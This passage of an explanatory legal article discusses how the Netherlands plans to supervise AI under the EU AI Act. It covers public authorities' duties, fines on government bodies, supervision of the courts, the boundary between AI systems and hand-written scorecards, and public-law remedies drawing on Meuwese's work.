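A postdoctoral researcher works with them, and the study focuses on the Netherlands. Leiden University's *Funding for research on AI Act* also describes a broader aim of learning what good legislation requires in fields where statistical and computational reasoning dominate. The university's descriptions do not yet report any findings.

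The project could produce evidence that the 2024 article lacked, for example on whether organisations read their duties too broadly or drop useful systems. It may also find interpretations that a court later rejects, by which time companies may have built their procedures around them.

### Providers outside the EU

The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems in it. In 2024 Meuwese and Wolswinkel wrote that the Act depends on member states having enough enforcement capacity to reach these providers. They thought it might also benefit from a "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide voluntarily follow EU rules because the European market is so large, but they considered this uncertain. They added that the legislature had not intended this effect to take the form of over-compliance or avoidance.

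The 2026 amendments change the first part of this argument. Many of the best-known foreign providers build systems on their own models, so enforcing the Act against them now depends on the AI Office's capacity. The amending law requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. National capacity still matters for enforcement against foreign companies that build on someone else's model, and the AI Office can call on national authorities when it carries out inspections in their country.

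Meuwese and Wolswinkel contrast the Act with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which depends on attracting many signatories outside Europe. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Signing commits a country only to broad principles, whereas the Act gives authorities specific rules to enforce against companies.

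Within the EU, the convention reinforces the Act. The EU decided to sign on behalf of all member states, on the grounds that the AI Act and other EU law would be the only means of implementing the convention there. Meuwese and Wolswinkel think this presents AI as an EU competence more firmly than Article 114, the internal-market provision on which the Act is based, can justify. They also see a possible benefit for the EU, because countries elsewhere that need detailed rules to implement the convention may use the AI Act as a blueprint.

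## Supervising AI used by public authorities

The AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. A benefits agency that uses an AI system is a deployer, and an agency that builds its own system is usually the provider too. Meuwese and Wolswinkel point out that many of the high-risk uses in Annex III are public tasks by nature. These include deciding who receives social benefits, assessing asylum applications and evaluating evidence in criminal investigations.

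Someone who needs social assistance cannot switch to another benefits agency the way a shopper who distrusts a product can buy a different one. If a regulator stops an agency's software, the agency still has to pay benefits the next day, whereas a toy can be taken off the market without much harm to the public. The state also supervises itself. The AP takes its decisions independently, but the cabinet and parliament set its budget and write the law that gives it its powers. Fundamental rights also apply more directly to public authorities, because most of these rights primarily protect citizens against the government, according to *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), an overview by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens).

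In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums. One of its risk-selection systems used nationality as an indicator. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In a newspaper interview summarised in Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on use of AI by public authorities*, Meuwese called the affair an extreme example of problems with government technology. She observed that citizens sometimes find it almost impossible to check whether an authority has treated them correctly. According to the summary, an overly strict fraud policy was also to blame. A supervisor of AI systems could not have corrected that policy.

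### Three duties for public deployers

If a benefits agency uses a high-risk AI system to help decide whose benefit to stop, Article 26 requires it to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

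A supervisor can check training records and logs fairly easily. It is harder to tell whether an official with forty files to finish that day judges each one or just follows the score. The AP could look at how often officials depart from the system's advice, but a low rate does not prove that oversight has failed, because the advice may be good.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a system is first used. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect and what harm those groups might suffer. They must also set out how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

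The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need its approval. The article sets no level of risk at which the agency must abandon its plan, so a complete assessment can still describe a bad plan. The AP can, however, compare the assessment with what the agency later does, for instance if the agency promised that an official would review every decision.

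Under Article 86, a person whose benefit the agency stops on the basis of the system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

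National law may add to deployers' duties, but the Dutch government has chosen not to do so in the draft Implementation Act, according to Conventus Law. All three duties depend on the delayed high-risk rules, so they do not bind agencies before December 2027. An agency with an older system may have until August 2030.

### The AP, the police and migration authorities

The AP would supervise AI in public benefits, policing and migration. For police and migration uses, the AI Act requires a supervisor with the independence of a data protection authority. The state secretary for economic affairs took this requirement into account, according to the April letter to parliament, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). As a further safeguard, the draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*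 would prevent the minister from setting policy rules for the AP where it supervises high-risk AI in areas such as policing, migration and elections, though the minister could set them on sandboxes and cooperation.

This independence matters more here than in most fields because outsiders can see less. Public bodies generally have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, but police and migration systems are registered in a non-public section. A journalist or lawyer may therefore never learn that a system exists, although the AP can look it up.

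In the Tweede Kamer, the PRO party asked how the cabinet would improve knowledge about AI in policing, migration and the courts, and what this would cost. The AP already has some of the legal knowledge, since it supervises how the police handle personal data. It would still need people who can test a model that ranks asylum applications and understand how officials use the ranking.

### What fundamental rights authorities add

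The Dutch list of fundamental rights authorities includes the human rights institute, the AP as data protection authority, and several judicial bodies. Under Article 77 as adopted in 2024, these authorities can request the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documentation does not show whether the system has infringed fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

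This could help in a discrimination case, for example when a parent suspects that an agency's risk model targets people with a second nationality but cannot see the model. The human rights institute could obtain the documentation and ask the AP to have the model tested. But it could not fine the agency under the AI Act, and its judgments on discrimination are not binding.

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens describes market surveillance authorities as key because they have to involve the fundamental rights authorities at the right moment. It also warns that no general checklist can establish whether a system respects fundamental rights, since this depends on the setting and the people affected. A regulator used to checking products against standards may therefore not recognise when a problem calls for involving the College.

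The draft Implementation Act requires the authorities to make and publish the necessary cooperation agreements. It also lets the fundamental rights authorities exchange information, including personal data. For a benefits system, one of those authorities would be the AP itself. Its AI supervisors would have to work with its privacy supervisors, whom the bill deliberately places in a separate part of the organisation.

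### Fining the government

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. The draft Implementation Act gives the AP power to fine breaches of all three duties and cites Articles 27 and 86 by number. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the percentage means little for a body without turnover. No article in the draft exempts or even mentions public bodies.

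The draft bill most likely allows fines on public authorities, because the Act's definition of a deployer includes them. But it doesn't say so expressly, whereas the Dutch law that implements the GDPR states that the AP can fine public bodies. A ministry contesting an AI Act fine could argue that the legislature would have been just as explicit here if it had meant to allow one. A sentence in the final bill stating that public authorities can be fined would remove the doubt.

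Critics can object that fining a public authority only moves public money around, and that the authority may pass the cost on to the people it serves. The AP fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in the benefits scandal. The fine put an official finding on record, but it came long after the harm. An order to change or stop a system would protect people sooner, and the draft allows the AP to issue one and enforce it at the offender's expense.

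### Supervising the courts

AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case is also high-risk. The cabinet proposes two supervisors for this kind of AI. The Procurator General at the Supreme Court, an independent official who advises that court, would supervise most courts. The president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State would supervise that division.

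The state secretary gives judicial independence as the reason, because the AI Act does not allow supervision to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. If the AP could order a court to stop using a legal research tool, it might affect pending cases. The AP is also a party in court whenever a company challenges one of its fines, so it would be supervising the judges who review its work.

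The two judicial supervisors would have much weaker powers than the AP. They could not use the draft Act's enforcement chapter, which contains the fines, orders and inspectors' special powers. Someone who thinks a court has broken the AI Act could ask the Procurator General to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, unless the complaint is about the content of a ruling. The Procurator General could refuse, for example if the request is clearly unfounded or comes unreasonably late. Otherwise the Supreme Court would investigate and give a reasoned decision on whether the court broke the AI Act.

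Judges would then be supervising judges, and the Supreme Court would rule on complaints about itself. Giving the job to a regulator outside the judiciary would solve that problem but compromise the judicial independence that the Act is meant to protect. The proposal keeps somewhat more distance between supervisor and court than the existing arrangement for personal data. The boards of two specialised appeal courts themselves supervise data protection in judicial work, according to advice on the bill from the Rechtspraak (2026), the organisation of the Dutch courts. Under the AI Act, the Procurator General would supervise both courts from outside.

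### Algorithms that are not AI systems

None of these supervisors can use the AI Act against software that is not an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such a system may also adapt after deployment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a similar definition.

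Meuwese and Wolswinkel dispute the common assumption that the AI Act covers all algorithms. As an example of this assumption, they cite a Dutch member of the European Parliament who said in December 2023 that the technical features behind the benefits scandal were now banned. They note that recital 12 excludes simpler traditional software and systems based on rules set solely by people.

The benefits agency might choose 1,000 of its 100,000 recipients for a check in one of two ways. In the first, officials write a scorecard that gives recipients three points for a recent change in income, two for a late form and one for a change of address, and the agency checks those with the most points. In the second, a model learns from 5,000 earlier checks which characteristics went together with errors, and then ranks everyone by predicted risk.

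| | Hand-written scorecard | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Probably not, because people set all the rules | Yes, because it infers how to rank people |
| Articles 26, 27 and 86 | Do not apply | Apply if the system is high-risk |
| AP's powers under the AI Act | None | Investigation, orders and probably fines |
| GDPR and administrative law | Apply | Apply |

The scorecard and the model may select many of the same people. A scorecard can also discriminate, for instance if officials give points for a foreign surname, and a model may have been better tested. It makes little difference to the person under suspicion whether an official set the weights or a computer calculated them.

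A mixed version would be harder to classify. Suppose an analyst calculates the weights from statistics on earlier cases and officials then copy them into a fixed scorecard. The scorecard only adds up points, but people did not set its rules entirely by themselves. An agency could argue that its software makes no inferences, and a claimant could answer that the inference happened when the analyst calculated the weights.

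Even the trained model may not count as high-risk. Annex III covers AI that authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them. The agency could argue that its model only decides whom to check, but this looks weak because the purpose of the check is to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. Nor could the agency rely on the exemption for low-risk systems, since a system that profiles people never qualifies for it.

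The Act's bans offer little help. It prohibits predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, but Meuwese and Wolswinkel note that the European Parliament failed to extend this ban to administrative offences, which can include breaches of benefit rules. The ban on social scoring could apply if an agency used irrelevant behaviour against people. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens gives the example of linking access to social security to overdue library books.

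Reading the definition broadly could close the gap. This would protect more people and give agencies less reason to relabel their software, but it would go against the wording of the recital. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expect that someone will sooner or later ask the EU's Court of Justice to rule on the definition, however broadly people read it until then. They would like more debate about the definition. In the Tweede Kamer, PRO asked which existing algorithms the Act covers and whether the government could clarify the grey areas in advance.

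The draft Implementation Act partly addresses this by requiring the supervisors to agree on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. That could prevent the AP and the financial regulators from disagreeing about which algorithms the AI Act covers, but it cannot bring an excluded algorithm within the Act. Meuwese and Wolswinkel also think the Act's high-risk requirements may spread to other algorithms. For example, an agency could voluntarily assess how its scorecard affects fundamental rights, but the AP could not use the AI Act to force it to.

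### Remedies in public law

Public law can apply to both the scorecard and the model, and Meuwese has written about several ways to use it. Her 2020 note *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* discusses the SyRI judgment. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from different authorities to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, mainly because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough.

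The court did not need to decide whether SyRI was AI. It could also set aside the legislation itself, whereas a market surveillance authority can act only against a system or the organisation responsible for it. But civil society organisations had to bring the case, and the court ruled years after the government adopted the rules for SyRI in 2014. A judgment on one law also leaves agencies that use other systems unsure what they may do.

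General legislation could give more agencies an answer at once. *De A is van algoritme* (Al Khatib, Lokin, Bruggeman and Meuwese, 2024) discusses how to strengthen the General Administrative Law Act with regard to algorithms. The act, which governs how Dutch authorities make decisions, already requires them to prepare decisions carefully and give reasons, and it lets citizens object and go to court.

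New rules in this act could apply to every algorithm used in a decision, whether or not it is AI. A court can annul the decision that harmed someone, which a market surveillance authority cannot do. But Parliament would first have to adopt such rules. Under the existing procedure, people also generally cannot challenge being chosen for a check until the agency reduces or stops their benefit, because the choice is usually not a formal decision. Someone whom the agency checks every year without finding anything may never be able to challenge this.

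Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) discuss "algoprudence" as a way to use machine-learning algorithms responsibly. The word is a play on jurisprudence and refers to published judgments on individual algorithms. Leiden University links it to a report on risk profiling in the re-examination of social welfare, which resembles the problem of the 1,000 checks.

A panel could judge, for example, whether an agency may fairly use a recipient's address to predict errors. Other agencies could then consult its reasoning before they build their own systems. A market surveillance authority can also publish guidance, but it has to stay within the AI Act. A panel could go further and consider a scorecard or a choice that is lawful but unfair. The panel's judgments would not bind anyone, however. Agencies might submit only the algorithms they are proud of, and a judgment that suits one city's welfare office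 may not suit another's.

Citizens can use these remedies only if they know an algorithm played a part. Meuwese worked on this problem with Brinkman, Çapkurt and Bazzi in *Informatierechten bij profilering* (2025), a report on information rights in profiling. Meuwese, Brinkman and Çapkurt also worked on an accompanying roadmap. Leiden University announced tools to help public authorities be more transparent about algorithmic profiling.

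The GDPR gives people rights to information about how their personal data is used, so these rights also apply to a hand-written scorecard. Someone can ask the agency directly, without waiting for a regulator to investigate. But the right to an explanation of the logic involved mainly concerns fully automated decisions with serious effects, and an agency may say that its score only prompts an official to look more closely. It may also withhold details that would help people avoid checks. The person might then learn that the agency used a scorecard but not how many points a late form counted for.
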